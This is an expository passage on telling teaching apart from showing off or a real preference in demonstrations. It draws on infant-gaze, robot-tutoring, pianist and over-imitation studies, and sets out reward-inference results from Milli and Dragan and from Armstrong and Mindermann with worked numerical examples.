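Communicative cues can indicate whom a demonstration is for. In *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, Csibra distinguishes an informative intention, to make someone aware of something, from a communicative intention, to make them recognize that informative intention. People can tell that someone is addressing them before they know the message, as when a stranger speaks to them in a foreign language. Eye contact is a good cue because it picks out one person. Speech alone doesn't, but the high, slow, exaggerated tone adults use with infants helps show that an infant is the addressee.

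People are sensitive to such signals from an early age. Csibra describes an experiment in which 3-day-old babies saw one photograph of a face looking at them and another of a face looking away. They preferred the direct gaze, and no baby showed the opposite preference.

But a demonstrator can teach without these signals. The pedagogic demonstrator in the model intends only to inform the learner and doesn't mind whether the learner notices that intention. A parent whose child dislikes lessons might take the orange detour within the child's sight while carefully avoiding looking at the child. The signals also don't reliably indicate teaching, because people who want to impress need someone to look too. Someone might say "Watch this!" before showing off a cartwheel.

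### Audiences that are hard to see

Comparing a person's behavior across audiences is difficult because the observer needs to know what the person does when they feel alone. A visible camera or an experimenter with a notebook is an audience. Even the students who pressed keys anonymously knew that researchers would receive the results. The researchers suspected that the students put in some of their effort for the Rifle Association because they felt obliged to do what they had signed up for.

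The audience doesn't have to be present, either. Students in the public group reported their effort only after they had finished, and people in the Show group expected a partner to see their moves later. Someone walking the grid alone may be recording or practicing a lesson.

This possibility can weaken the test considerably. If a teacher who is alone would take the detour only by mistake, seeing it lowers the odds of teaching over a liking from 6:1 to 1:2, as it did with the wall. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the person, though apparently alone, expects a naive learner to see a recording. The teacher's probability of taking the detour rises from 0.05 to

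$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.215$$

and the odds fall only to about 2.2:1, so teaching remains the more probable explanation.

An observer can also wrongly assume that they are the intended audience. Someone who already knows that orange is safe learns nothing from watching a person cross it, so they may suspect that the person is showing off or likes orange. But the person may be teaching a child across the room, whom the observer might notice by following the person's gaze. The audience is harder to identify in a recording. A cook who slows down and looks into the camera is clearly addressing somebody, but the viewer can't tell from the look whether that is beginners or other cooks.

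## Watching the same person repeatedly

A teacher who repeats a demonstration has less to convey the second time, because the learner has already learned something from the first, while someone who likes orange has the same reason to visit it as before. An observer who watches many rounds can use this difference to tell the two apart, but it matters whether the person walks the same grid in front of one learner, walks it in front of a new learner each time, or does many different tasks.

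### How the belief bonus shrinks

Suppose a person walks the seven-tile row several times in front of one learner, who remembers the earlier rounds. The step onto orange multiplies this learner's odds that orange is safe by 39. A learner who expected noisier behavior would learn less from the step, so the table also includes one for whom it only triples the odds. The table gives the probability that each learner assigns to the true reward function. This probability starts at 1/8 and can't go above 1/4 as long as the person shows only orange.

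| Visits seen | Belief (odds × 39) | Rise | Belief (odds × 3) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1250 | | 0.1250 | |
| 1 | 0.2438 | 0.1188 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.2498 | 0.0061 | 0.2250 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 0.2500 | 0.0002 | 0.2411 | 0.0161 |

With a weight of $\beta = 10$ on the learner's belief, the first visit earns the teacher a bonus of 1.19 points with the first learner, and the second earns 0.06. A visit has to earn at least 0.836 points to justify the two extra moves, so the teacher takes the detour once and walks straight from then on.

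With the second learner, a teacher needs a larger $\beta$ for any visit to be worthwhile. At $\beta = 25$, the highest value Ho and colleagues tried in their fits, the first three visits earn 1.56, 0.94 and 0.40 points, so two are worthwhile. The teacher may make both in the first round, since a second visit takes two moves there too.

However the visits are spread out, the rises can't add up to more than 1/8. If $n$ visits each earn at least 0.836 points, then

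$$0.836\,n \le \frac{\beta}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le 0.15\,\beta$$

This allows one visit at $\beta = 10$ and three at $\beta = 25$, whereas a constant liking would not limit the number of visits. Ten deliberate detours in front of the same attentive learner would require a $\beta$ of about 67. At that value, teaching the whole reward function would be worth almost six times as much as reaching the goal.

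So repeated detours are strong evidence against teaching. If a teacher would repeat the detour only by mistake, as with the wall, the odds of teaching over liking fall from 6:1 to 1:2 after a second detour and 1:24 after a third. If the person instead walks straight both times, the odds rise to about 34:1.

The bonus shrinks only for what the learner already knows. A teacher who shows orange in one round, purple in the next and blue in the third earns more each time, so an observer who measures only total exaggeration could see it grow over three lessons and then disappear.

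### Errors, new learners and imitations of both

In the model, the teacher forecasts the learner's belief but never checks the forecast against what the learner does. Exaggeration therefore fades at the same rate even if the learner keeps making mistakes. To predict that exaggeration returns after an error, we have to let the teacher update the forecast based on the learner's actions.

Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the learner wasn't paying attention during the first detour. Another visit would earn an expected 0.29 points, which isn't enough to justify a second detour. The learner then tries a grid with orange on the direct route, and walks around the orange. A learner who missed the lesson does this with probability 0.95, compared with 0.05 for one who got it. The teacher is now 83 percent sure that the learner missed it, so the expected bonus rises to 0.99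 points and the detour is worthwhile again.

A new learner has the same effect even without an error, because the belief starts again at 1/8. The table compares these predictions with the predictions for other motives.

| Motive | Learner has succeeded | Learner then makes an error | New learner arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Fades | Returns | Restarts |
| Stable liking, or habit | Continues | Continues | Continues |
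| Liking that wears off, or fatigue | Fades | Stays away | Stays away |
| Wish to impress | Fades | Stays away | Restarts |
| Teaching, with doubts about the learner | Continues for a while | Continues | Restarts |

Fading alone is poor evidence of teaching. Someone whose first three visits to orange are worth 1.56, 0.94 and 0.40 points to them, because the novelty wears off, matches the teacher with $\beta = 25$ visit for visit. An observer can separate the two by bringing in a new learner without giving the person a rest, or by giving the person a rest without changing the learner. The new learner should revive the teacher's detour and the rest should revive the bored person's appetite. (The rest must be short, or the teacher may suspect that the learner has forgotten.)

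Fatigue makes every extra move harder, so it can lead both teachers and people who like orange to stop taking detours. It should also slow their ordinary moves, which the observer can check.

A new audience also makes the walker want to impress again, since the newcomers haven't seen how graceful the walker is. The learner's error is more useful for distinguishing teaching from showing off, because a teacher can infer from it that the lesson failed, but a show-off can't infer whether the audience admired the performance.

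Habit causes the opposite mistake by making a teacher appear to have a stable preference. An instructor who has shown the same detour to hundreds of beginners may keep making it in front of people who already know it well. Moving the orange tile can help distinguish habit from preference, since someone following a habitual route may keep going to the tile's old location.

A teacher who doubts that the learner understood is harder to recognize. Suppose a learner has to say whether something is true or false. A learner who doesn't know the answer is right half the time, and one who does is right 95 percent of the time. If the teacher starts at even odds that the learner knows, one right answer raises that probability to only 66 percent, and it takes four in a row to pass 90 percent. With eight possible answers instead of two, one right answer would raise it to 88 percent. When a learner could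 easily have guessed right, an observer shouldn't count continued exaggeration after one or two successes as evidence that the demonstrator likes exaggerating.

### Do teachers adjust as learners improve?

The closest match to the predicted pattern comes from mothers showing infants how to nest cups. According to a project report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research, mothers moved the cups along longer and more varied paths when an 11- to 13-month-old didn't try to nest them, and along shorter and less varied paths when the infant did. The actions of 6- to 8-month-olds had no such effect. Infants of that age lack the motor skill to nest cups, so a mother can learn little from how they handle them about whether the lesson is working. A mother who only enjoyed sweeping movements would have no reason to respond to the older infants' attempts.

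A robot gives researchers more control, because they can decide whether the learner appears to understand. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults to teach eight everyday actions to a humanoid robot. The robot moved the object either along the path the person had shown or straight to its final position. It handled a given action the same way however often the person demonstrated it.

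*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* reports that people gave an average of 2.64 demonstrations when the robot reproduced only the end position and 1.56 when it copied the movement. The average was highest, at 2.99, when the task depended on the movement, as in wiping a window, and the robot did not copy it. This fits a teacher who repeats a lesson until it works. But people gave up after about three attempts even though the robot had not improved, so something other than the learner's belief made them stop. They may have been tired or decided that the robot couldn't do the task.

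An earlier analysis by the same team complicates the prediction that exaggeration returns after an error. People simplified their second demonstration if the robot had got the action wrong, and emphasized the important parts if it had got the action partly right. An observer who looks only for bigger movements would mistake the simpler version for a loss of interest in teaching.

People may also fail to adjust because the learner gives them too little feedback. In *Effects of different kinds of robot feedback*, Fischer, Lohan and colleagues (2013) found that tutors adapted to a robot only when it responded to their social behavior, not when it just tracked the objects they were showing. So if someone's exaggeration stays constant in front of an unresponsive learner, that is weak evidence that they aren't teaching.

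*Motion tracking of parents’ infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions* (van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports how demonstrations changed with the learner. Forty parents each demonstrated four unfamiliar objects to an adult, then to their own 14-month-old, then to another adult. With the infant, they repeated the demonstrations more often, held the objects closer and showed the effects for longer. Steady fatigue or boredom can't explain this, because either would have put the middle session between the other two. However, infants differ from adults in much more than what they know about the objects, so the result shows that parents adapt to a new partner but doesn't show that they start exaggerating again because the partner is ignorant.

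There is also some evidence that people keep track of a shared history. In *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) studied pairs who repeatedly performed a task together, with one person leading. The leaders shaped their signals based on past interactions, and their signaling improved the pair's later performance.

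People's own accounts of teaching include both giving less help as the learner improves and doubting whether it has fully learned. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots early, midway and late in their training, and asked how they would help. In the 204 answers, people gave errors as reasons to step in, but also progress that deserved encouragement. Some would have held back once the robot was doing well, to let it work independently or to test what it had learned. Others wanted it to repeat the process many times so that its behavior became stable. The participants never got to teach, but their stated intentions suggest that some teachers stop soon after a success and others continue well past it.

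None of these experiments followed the same teachers through a success, an error and a change of learner while also observing people who simply liked the movement. The evidence supports parts of the pattern but doesn't establish how reliably an observer could use all of it.

### When more copies add nothing

A museum guide shows visitors how to grind grain with a stone, using slow, sweeping strokes. Every hour, the guide repeats the demonstration for a new group that knows as little as the last. Someone who watches all year will know the guide's movements in great detail but may be no closer to knowing whether the guide exaggerates for the visitors or enjoys sweeping strokes.

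In the orange grid, the teacher's bonus never shrinks if every round has a new learner, so the teacher may take the detour with probability 0.6 every time, just like someone who likes orange. An observer can estimate the detour rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 100 rounds and about half a point after 10,000. But both explanations imply the same rate, so a more precise estimate favors neither, and the odds stay at 6:1. The extra rounds only rule out noise, whose probability falls from 13 percent after one detour to 0.1 percent after three.

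If the rates differ slightly, repeated rounds help, but slowly. Suppose the teacher takes the detour 60 percent of the time and the person who likes orange takes it 55 percent of the time. An observer watching a teacher would typically need almost 600 rounds for the odds in favor of teaching to grow by a factor of 20. The two models would also have to be accurate to within a few percentage points, which is difficult for models of human behavior. A single round in front of a learner who already knows about orange would usually be more informative.

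### One person, many tasks

Watching someone do different tasks helps distinguish teaching from a different reward if the tasks give the person different things to teach. A learner may not know about orange in one grid and about purple in the next. A teacher's detours then change with what the learner doesn't know, while someone who likes orange keeps detouring to orange.

Skilled performers can be selective in this way. In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) had pianists play a piece either for an audience or to teach novices a technique, which was either articulation (how smooth or detached the notes are) or dynamics (how loud they are). The pianists' exaggerations were specific to the technique they were teaching. A pianist who generally liked to play dramatically should exaggerate everything, whatever the lesson is about.

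Each participant in the tile game of Ho and colleagues also completed many tasks, playing eight rounds with different safe colors. The model assumes that the learner starts every round ignorant, so the data can't show fading, but they do allow a separate fit for each participant. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better the teaching model fits than the literal one. If the teaching model's extra parameters are useless, the statistic should average about three per person, which is the number of extra parameters given in the main text.

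The average was 3.47 in the Do group and 13.50 in the Show group. When the researchers randomly reshuffled people between the groups 10,000 times, they never got a difference that large.

These averages separate the groups much better than they separate individuals. The statistic had a standard deviation of 8.78 in the Show group and 4.63 in the Do group. The usual cutoff for rejecting the literal model for one person is 7.8, which would misclassify a Show participant one standard deviation below that group's average (about 4.7) and a Do participant one standard deviation above theirs (about 8.1). The estimates of $\beta$ also vary from person to person by more than their averages (5.31 for Show and 2.55 for Do). Eight rounds are often too few to tell whether a particular person is teaching, even when the only alternative is ordinary play.

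### Risky jumps

In the jumping task (Experiment 2a of the same paper), a player can communicate by taking a risk. A player who tries to jump over a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points if the green tiles are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, because jumps from weak tiles land on red more often.

Suppose a player can walk safely around the red tile but loses 3 points for the extra steps. A literal player jumps if they know the tiles are strong and walks around if they know the tiles are weak. Someone who sees the player try the jump can infer that the tiles are strong, even if the player lands on red.

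This works only if the observer thinks about what the player was trying to do. Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who expected this kind of observer and teachers who expected one that only counts how often jumps succeed. Both kinds of teacher made more jumps than a literal player, but only the first kind took more risky ones. Like the first kind, people in the Show group made more jumps than the Do group (about 0.71 more per round), and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high.

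A taste for risk could produce some of the same choices as teaching. If the safe way loses only 2 points, a literal player takes it even when the tiles are strong, because the jump loses half a point more on average. A teacher may jump anyway to show that the tiles are strong, and so will a thrill-seeker who finds the excitement worth half a point. Rounds with weak tiles may not reveal the thrill-seeker, who would jump there only if the excitement were worth 5.5 points. Safe jumps are a better clue, because a teacher can use them to show how far the tiles carry a player, while a thrill-seeker gets no excitement from them.

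The teaching model's advantage was much smaller in the Do group, who had nobody to teach, than in the Show group. The statistic was 174.27 for Do (about 4.5 per person) and 1328.24 for Show (about 32.4 per person). The average estimate of $\beta$ was 1.49 for Do and 5.68 for Show.

Whether the Do result is evidence that these players were teaching depends on how one allows for the teaching model's flexibility. The supplementary materials count four extra parameters per person instead of three. Chance alone would then give about 156 for the Do group instead of 117, and a result of 174 would be unremarkable ($p \approx .15$). Even with three parameters, the Akaike information criterion, a common way to penalize flexible models, requires an improvement of two points per parameter, or 234 for the Do group and 246 for the Show group. The Do group falls short of its threshold, while the Show group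 far exceeds its own. The standard test is also questionable here, because the parameters describing the imagined observer have no effect when $\beta$ is zero.

If the literal model really does fit poorly, habit may be the reason. Before the main task, all participants had played 16 rounds in which they had to find out whether the green tiles were strong or weak, and they couldn't try one without risking a red tile. Some of the Do players may have kept jumping to test the tiles, which would look much like jumping to teach.

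More rounds could make this mistake worse. If chance is calculated from the three extra parameters, the Do group's average exceeded it by about 1.5 points per person over 16 rounds. If the literal model is slightly wrong in the same way every time, the excess grows with the number of rounds, while the penalty for extra parameters stays at 6 points. After 160 rounds, the average would be about 18, and the Akaike criterion would also favor teaching. To avoid this, the observer could add to the comparison a literal player who enjoys jumping or taking risks, fit all the models to some of the rounds, and check which best predicts the rest.

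## The cost of choosing the wrong explanation

An observer often has to act before knowing why someone took a detour. Suppose a household robot has watched its owner cross an orange tile and now has to walk the same grid for the owner. Its choice should depend on how probable each explanation is and how much the owner would lose if the robot acted on the wrong one.

### What each mistake costs in the grid

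In the seven-tile row, the robot can walk straight to the goal, visit orange once on the way, or step on and off orange forever. The table shows how many points the owner loses compared with the best of these plans for the owner's true reward. Each liking is worth 1.19 points, as before.

| What the robot does | Owner was teaching | Owner likes the first visit | Owner likes every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
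| Walks straight | 0 | 0.32 | 3.25 |
| Visits orange once | 0.75 | 0 | 2.93 |
| Never finishes | 7.74 | 6.99 | 0 |

If the owner is teaching but the robot thinks the owner likes the first visit, it copies a pointless detour and loses 0.75 points every time. If it thinks the owner likes every visit, it never reaches the goal. If the robot instead mistakes a liking for teaching, it leaves out something the owner wants.

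Consider just the liking for a first visit. Let $p$ be its probability and $\ell$ its value in points. The detour is worthwhile for a certain liking of more than 0.836 points, so for an uncertain one it is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,\ell > 0.836$$

After one demonstration, the liking had a probability of 12 percent. At 1.19 points, walking straight then loses 0.04 points on average and the detour loses 0.66, so the robot should walk straight. After the second detour, the one with the wall, the liking was the most probable explanation at 63 percent. The robot should still walk straight, because that loses 0.20 points on average and the detour loses 0.28. It should detour only when the probability of the liking is above 70 percent.

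If the liking were worth 10 points, as much as the goal, 12 percent would be enough. Walking straight would lose about 1 point on average, compared with 0.66 for the detour. It is hard to infer the size of a liking from one detour, because anyone whose liking is worth more than 0.836 points has a reason to take the detour.

Sometimes the robot doesn't have to choose between the explanations. Both imply that orange is safe, so when a route over orange is as short as one over white, the robot can take it. It loses no points if the owner was teaching, and it pleases an owner who likes orange. If the detour was just noise, orange could still be dangerous, but given the 39:1 evidence from the step onto it, this risk lowers the score by less than 0.01 points on average. The robot can also ask the owner. If there is a 12 percent chance that the owner likes orange by 1.19 points, a truthful answer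 saves only 0.04 points per round, but it saves 0.66 if the liking is worth 10 points.

All these losses fall on the owner. Someone who watched the same detour but is walking the grid for their own benefit can ignore the owner's preferences and only needs to know which tiles are safe.

### Mistaking a literal person for a teacher

Milli and Dragan compare two other errors: interpreting a teacher literally and interpreting a literal person as a teacher. Their "pedagogic robot" is a pragmatic observer, so it is called a "pragmatic robot" here.

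In the paper's example, a robot must infer whether people may walk on the grass as well as the pavement. If the grass is forbidden, everyone uses the pavement. If it's allowed, a literal person picks either at random, while a teacher always picks the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, assigns a probability of two-thirds to the grass being forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, assigns a probability of 1, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was in fact literal.

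To put numbers on this, we can penalize the robot by the square of the gap between its belief in the truth and 1.

| Person | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Teacher | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. With $H_L$ and $H_P$ for the literal and pedagogic person, and $R_L$ and $R_P$ for the literal and pragmatic robot,

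$$U(H_P,R_P) \ge U(H_P,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_P)$$

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with one.
2. The teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as if the person had acted literally. The teacher doesn't have to be perfect, only no worse than the literal person.
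3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't help.

The inequalities imply that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than taking a teacher literally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the first error as always worse, but the inequalities also allow the two to be equally bad.

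The theorem guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case. That alone doesn't mean a robot should be literal, because it can't choose which kind of person it meets. In the grass example, the literal robot gives up 0.056 points with a teacher, and the pragmatic robot gives up 0.083 with a literal person. The pragmatic robot therefore does better on average if more than 60 percent of people are teaching.

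### Tests on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the paths people made in the tile game. Each robot guessed the reward function it rated most probable. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the Do group than the literal robot did with the Show group. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the Show group, who had been asked to teach, though this difference was not significant. The theory predicts that the pragmatic robot will do better with teachers, and it did when the teachers were simulated.

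One possible reason is that some people in the Show group weren't really teaching. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of that group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the Do group. The individual fits by Ho and colleagues overlapped too. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

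This explains only part of the result, because at 90 percent the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must also have differed from the teaching model in unidentified ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one.

### Why a better model of people didn't help

One possible remedy is to estimate how pedagogic people are. Milli and Dragan modeled each move as following the teaching model with probability $\alpha$ and the literal model otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best value for the Show group as a whole, this mixture predicted the group's moves far better than either pure model. But using it in the pragmatic robot did not make its estimates of the reward any more accurate.

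The paper uses a small example to show how this can happen. Nine people each take one of three paths, and each has either reward A or reward B.

| True reward | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 people | 1 person | none |
| B | none | 2 people | 4 people |

The first model gives every path exactly its observed frequency. The second does the same for A but reverses the two frequencies for B, giving path 2 a probability of 2/3 and path 3 a probability of 1/3. The nine observations are four times as probable under the first model as under the second, so the first clearly predicts behavior better.

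Suppose a robot has to infer the reward from the path, starting at even odds between A and B. Paths 1 and 3 identify the reward under both models, so the models differ only on the three people who took path 2. Under the first model, A and B are equally likely for these people, so the joint probability of their three true rewards is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Under the second, B is twice as likely as A, so the joint probability is $(1/3)(2/3)^2 \approx 0.148$. (The paper misprints the last exponent as 3.) The second model is therefore better at recovering the reward, even though it is worse at predicting the path.

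The example depends on the robot having a wrong prior. Six of the nine people had reward B, but the robot started at even odds, and the second model's mistake happened to offset this error. If the robot had started at 2 to 1 in favor of B, the first model would have scored 0.148 and the second 0.128. A perfect model with a correct prior can't score worse on average, but real models of people are imperfect, so they still can.

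*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the reward error consistently fell as the model came closer to the person's actual behavior. The study did not address cases where several rewards fit the same behavior, which is the main difficulty with detours.

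### When the person may like orange

Like the human observers in the tile game, Milli and Dragan's robots could not conclude that someone liked orange, so the literal robot could not mistake teaching for a preference. Its good performance therefore doesn't show that a literal reading is safe when such preferences are possible.

Suppose the literal robot uses the earlier priors and considers that the person might like orange, but not that the person might be teaching. After one detour, it gives a probability of 48 percent that the person likes orange. If the person repeats the detour for a new learner, this rises to 92 percent, well above the 70 percent at which the robot would start copying the detour. But the person may only have wanted to show that orange is safe.

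The theorem still holds for games that include likings, but people in those games may not meet the condition for its second step, which is that the teacher's behavior helps the literal robot at least as much as ordinary behavior would. A teacher who doesn't realize that the robot might infer a liking can give a demonstration that would be clear to a different observer but helps this robot less than ordinary behavior. A pragmatic robot that assumes everyone is teaching an ordinary reward is no safer, because it will ignore every real liking.

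### Inferring how someone teaches

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that a robot should stay uncertain about how a person teaches and update its beliefs about both the person's message and their teaching strategy with every action. A robot with a fixed assumption is the special case in which one teaching strategy has a prior probability of 1, so no later evidence can change that probability.

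In the paper's first example, a person points to one short screw, and the robot has to sort ten screws into short and long. Some people point to a screw near the boundary, such as the longest one they consider short. Others point to any short screw at random. If the person points to a 4 cm screw, the robot can infer that the boundary is close to 4 cm under the first strategy, but only that it is probably no lower than 4 cm under the second. On average across 100,000 simulated people, the robot that inferred the person's strategy made fewer mistakes than those that assumed one.

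Updating its odds also let the robot recover from a bad prior. In one test, 90 percent of people pointed near the boundary, but the robot started at even odds. A robot that stuck to those odds did worse than one that treated everyone as pointing near the boundary. The robot that updated its odds eventually did as well as one that was given each person's strategy from the start.

Losey and O'Malley then simulated 900 people demonstrating policies on 8-by-8 grids. A parameter $\phi$ between −1 and 1 set how strongly each person favored tiles with higher or lower rewards than the neighboring tiles. The robot that inferred both $\phi$ and the reward lost less reward than robots that assumed $\phi = 1$ or $\phi = -1$, at every noise level and for every number of tile features tested.

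However, these rival robots assumed the two extreme strategies. The comparison did not include a robot that assumed $\phi = 0$, the ordinary literal reading and the average of the simulated population. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence against assuming an extreme strategy than against reading people literally.

When Losey and O'Malley added random moves that the robot's model didn't include, the robot estimated the teacher's strategy less accurately but still chose actions about as well as a robot that knew the strategy. A wrong belief about how someone teaches is harmless if it doesn't change what the robot does. But Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that real people may use a strategy that isn't among the candidates. This is the main reason for caution, because all their teachers were simulated, and Milli and Dragan's attempt to estimate how pedagogic people are failed on data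 from real people.

### Why children copy unnecessary steps

Children also have to decide what to do about actions that seem pointless, and they often copy them. Psychologists call this over-imitation. *‘Over-imitation’*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies of it, beginning with a 2005 study by Horner and Whiten. In that study, children aged 3 to 4 and young chimpanzees watched someone take a treat out of a puzzle box using both necessary and unnecessary actions. Both tended to copy everything when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the unnecessary actions, but the children still copied them.

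Copying can be sensible even if the child doubts that the step matters. If there is a 10 percent chance that the treat won't come out without a tap on the lid, tapping is worthwhile as long as a tenth of the treat's value to the child outweighs the effort. But researchers have proposed several more specific explanations.

The first explanation is that children mistakenly believe the unnecessary steps help cause the result. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, trained 3- to 5-year-olds to spot "silly" actions on familiar containers and praised them for it. The children then watched the same adult open an unfamiliar, largely transparent object with some unnecessary steps. Left alone with it, they still copied these steps far more often than children who hadn't seen the adult. Many kept copying them after the experimenter said the study was over and asked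 them to check quickly whether a toy was inside. In another group, an explicit warning to leave out anything silly made no significant difference.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary. Hoehl and colleagues' review describes a further experiment in which children stopped copying actions on a second container once it was no longer connected to the one with the reward, as a causal explanation predicts. But other studies in the review found that children copied actions performed after the goal had already been reached. In one, those who copied an unnecessary action were more likely to call it silly afterwards.

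The second explanation is that children think the extra step is part of the right way to do the activity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, point out that copying alone can't show this, because children would copy the step whether they thought it was necessary, wanted to be like the adult or were following a rule. The researchers therefore had a puppet play the games too. The adult presented the games to some children as a method with a made-up name, such as "daxing", and to others as a way of getting a result, such as ringing bells. Children in both groups often copied the unnecessary step, but they protested only when the puppet left it out, and protested more if they had heard about a method. If they had merely thought the step was needed to ring the bells, they should have stopped objecting once the puppet rang them without it.

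Children may also copy to bond with the demonstrator. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study by Nielsen and Blank in which children saw one adult open a box with unnecessary actions and another open it without them. The children copied the unnecessary actions if the adult who had performed them stayed in the room, but not if that adult left. Even infants connect this kind of copying with social ties. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) showed 15-month-olds a character that followed one companion along a needlessly winding path and another along a path that walls made necessary. The infants looked longer when the character later approached the efficient companion (21.4 seconds compared with 14.0), which suggests that they expected it to prefer the inefficient one. The pattern reversed when the character had only watched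 the companions instead of following them. These results concern what infants expect of others, so they don't show why children copy. A wish to bond also doesn't easily explain why children correct a puppet.

Finally, children may infer that the adult is teaching. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, showed preschoolers five sequences of three actions on a toy. The three that produced music ended in the same two actions and differed only in the first, so the first might not have mattered. For some children, the adult claimed not to know how the toy worked. Of these 27 children, 10 copied a full successful sequence and 7 performed just the last two actions. For another 27, the adult said she knew how the toy worked and would show them. Now 14 copied a full sequence and none performed just the last two actions. (The remaining children in each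 group did something else.)

This is how a pragmatic observer reasons, since a helpful teacher who knew that two actions were enough would have shown only two. If the adult didn't choose the examples that carefully, the reasoning fails in the way Milli and Dragan warn about.

Teaching can't be the whole explanation either. Hoehl and colleagues report that 5-year-olds copied unnecessary actions about as often from a stranger who never addressed them as from an adult who did. Communication mattered more when a second adult showed the children the efficient way. Children whom the first adult had taught dropped the unnecessary actions only when the second adult also addressed them. Adults who didn't know they were in an experiment also copied a stranger's unnecessary actions.

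Hoehl and colleagues conclude that different motives matter in different situations. They mention one possibility that comes close to the different-reward hypothesis: a child may think the adult prefers to include the extra step, and copy it out of affection. The consequences of copying also matter, but not always. Children copied less when the unnecessary step destroyed something valuable belonging to the experimenter, yet in another study they repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet because they wouldn't leave out an unnecessary step.

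## What no amount of behavior can settle

The tests with walls, audiences and repeated rounds work only if the observer knows how a person turns wishes into actions. The tourist, for instance, takes the route worth the most points to them, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without this knowledge, behavior alone cannot rule out any reward, even if the observer can predict what the person would do in any situation.

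### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ specifies what the person values, and the planner $p$ is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward together explain a policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward and any policy $\pi$, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. So someone who detours over orange and then walks to the goal may love orange, or may hate both orange and the goal but be very bad at avoiding them.

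The table gives three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and what a robot would do if it adopted the reward in each.

| Planner | Reward | Robot with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no reason to do anything |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the person makes, 0 for any other | Copies every move |
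| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the person makes, 0 for any other | Avoids every move the person makes |

If a sensible planner and reward explain the behavior, so does the same reward with every sign reversed, combined with a planner that reverses the signs back before planning. A person walking to the goal could therefore be someone who wants to stay away from it and always chooses the action that is worst by their own reward.

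The robot can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, for any policy the robot follows, some reward function would make it lose at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

Watching the person in more environments normally narrows down the reward, because IRL holds the planner fixed and looks for one reward that fits everywhere. That doesn't work if the planner is unknown. We can treat all the grids, with their different walls, audiences and earlier rounds, as regions of one large environment. The person has a single policy for all of it, and the proof applies to that policy. Each new grid teaches the observer more about the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy from the start, and every reward still fits.

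### Preferring the simplest explanation

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue in three steps that this doesn't help:

1. A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair is much simpler than the policy.
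2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with another short addition. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, which probably makes it longer.

They illustrate how much a sensible pair has to specify with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible pair would have to give the exact size of the bias for each.

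The third step is a conjecture, and it faces a good objection. Human behavior is complicated, so a sensible pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. The shortest program for a degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra symbols, and a strict preference for short programs could pick the sensible one. But program length also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language could outweigh a difference of a few symbols. The objection also doesn't rule out the mirror image, which is about as short as the original.

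### Where the wish to teach belongs

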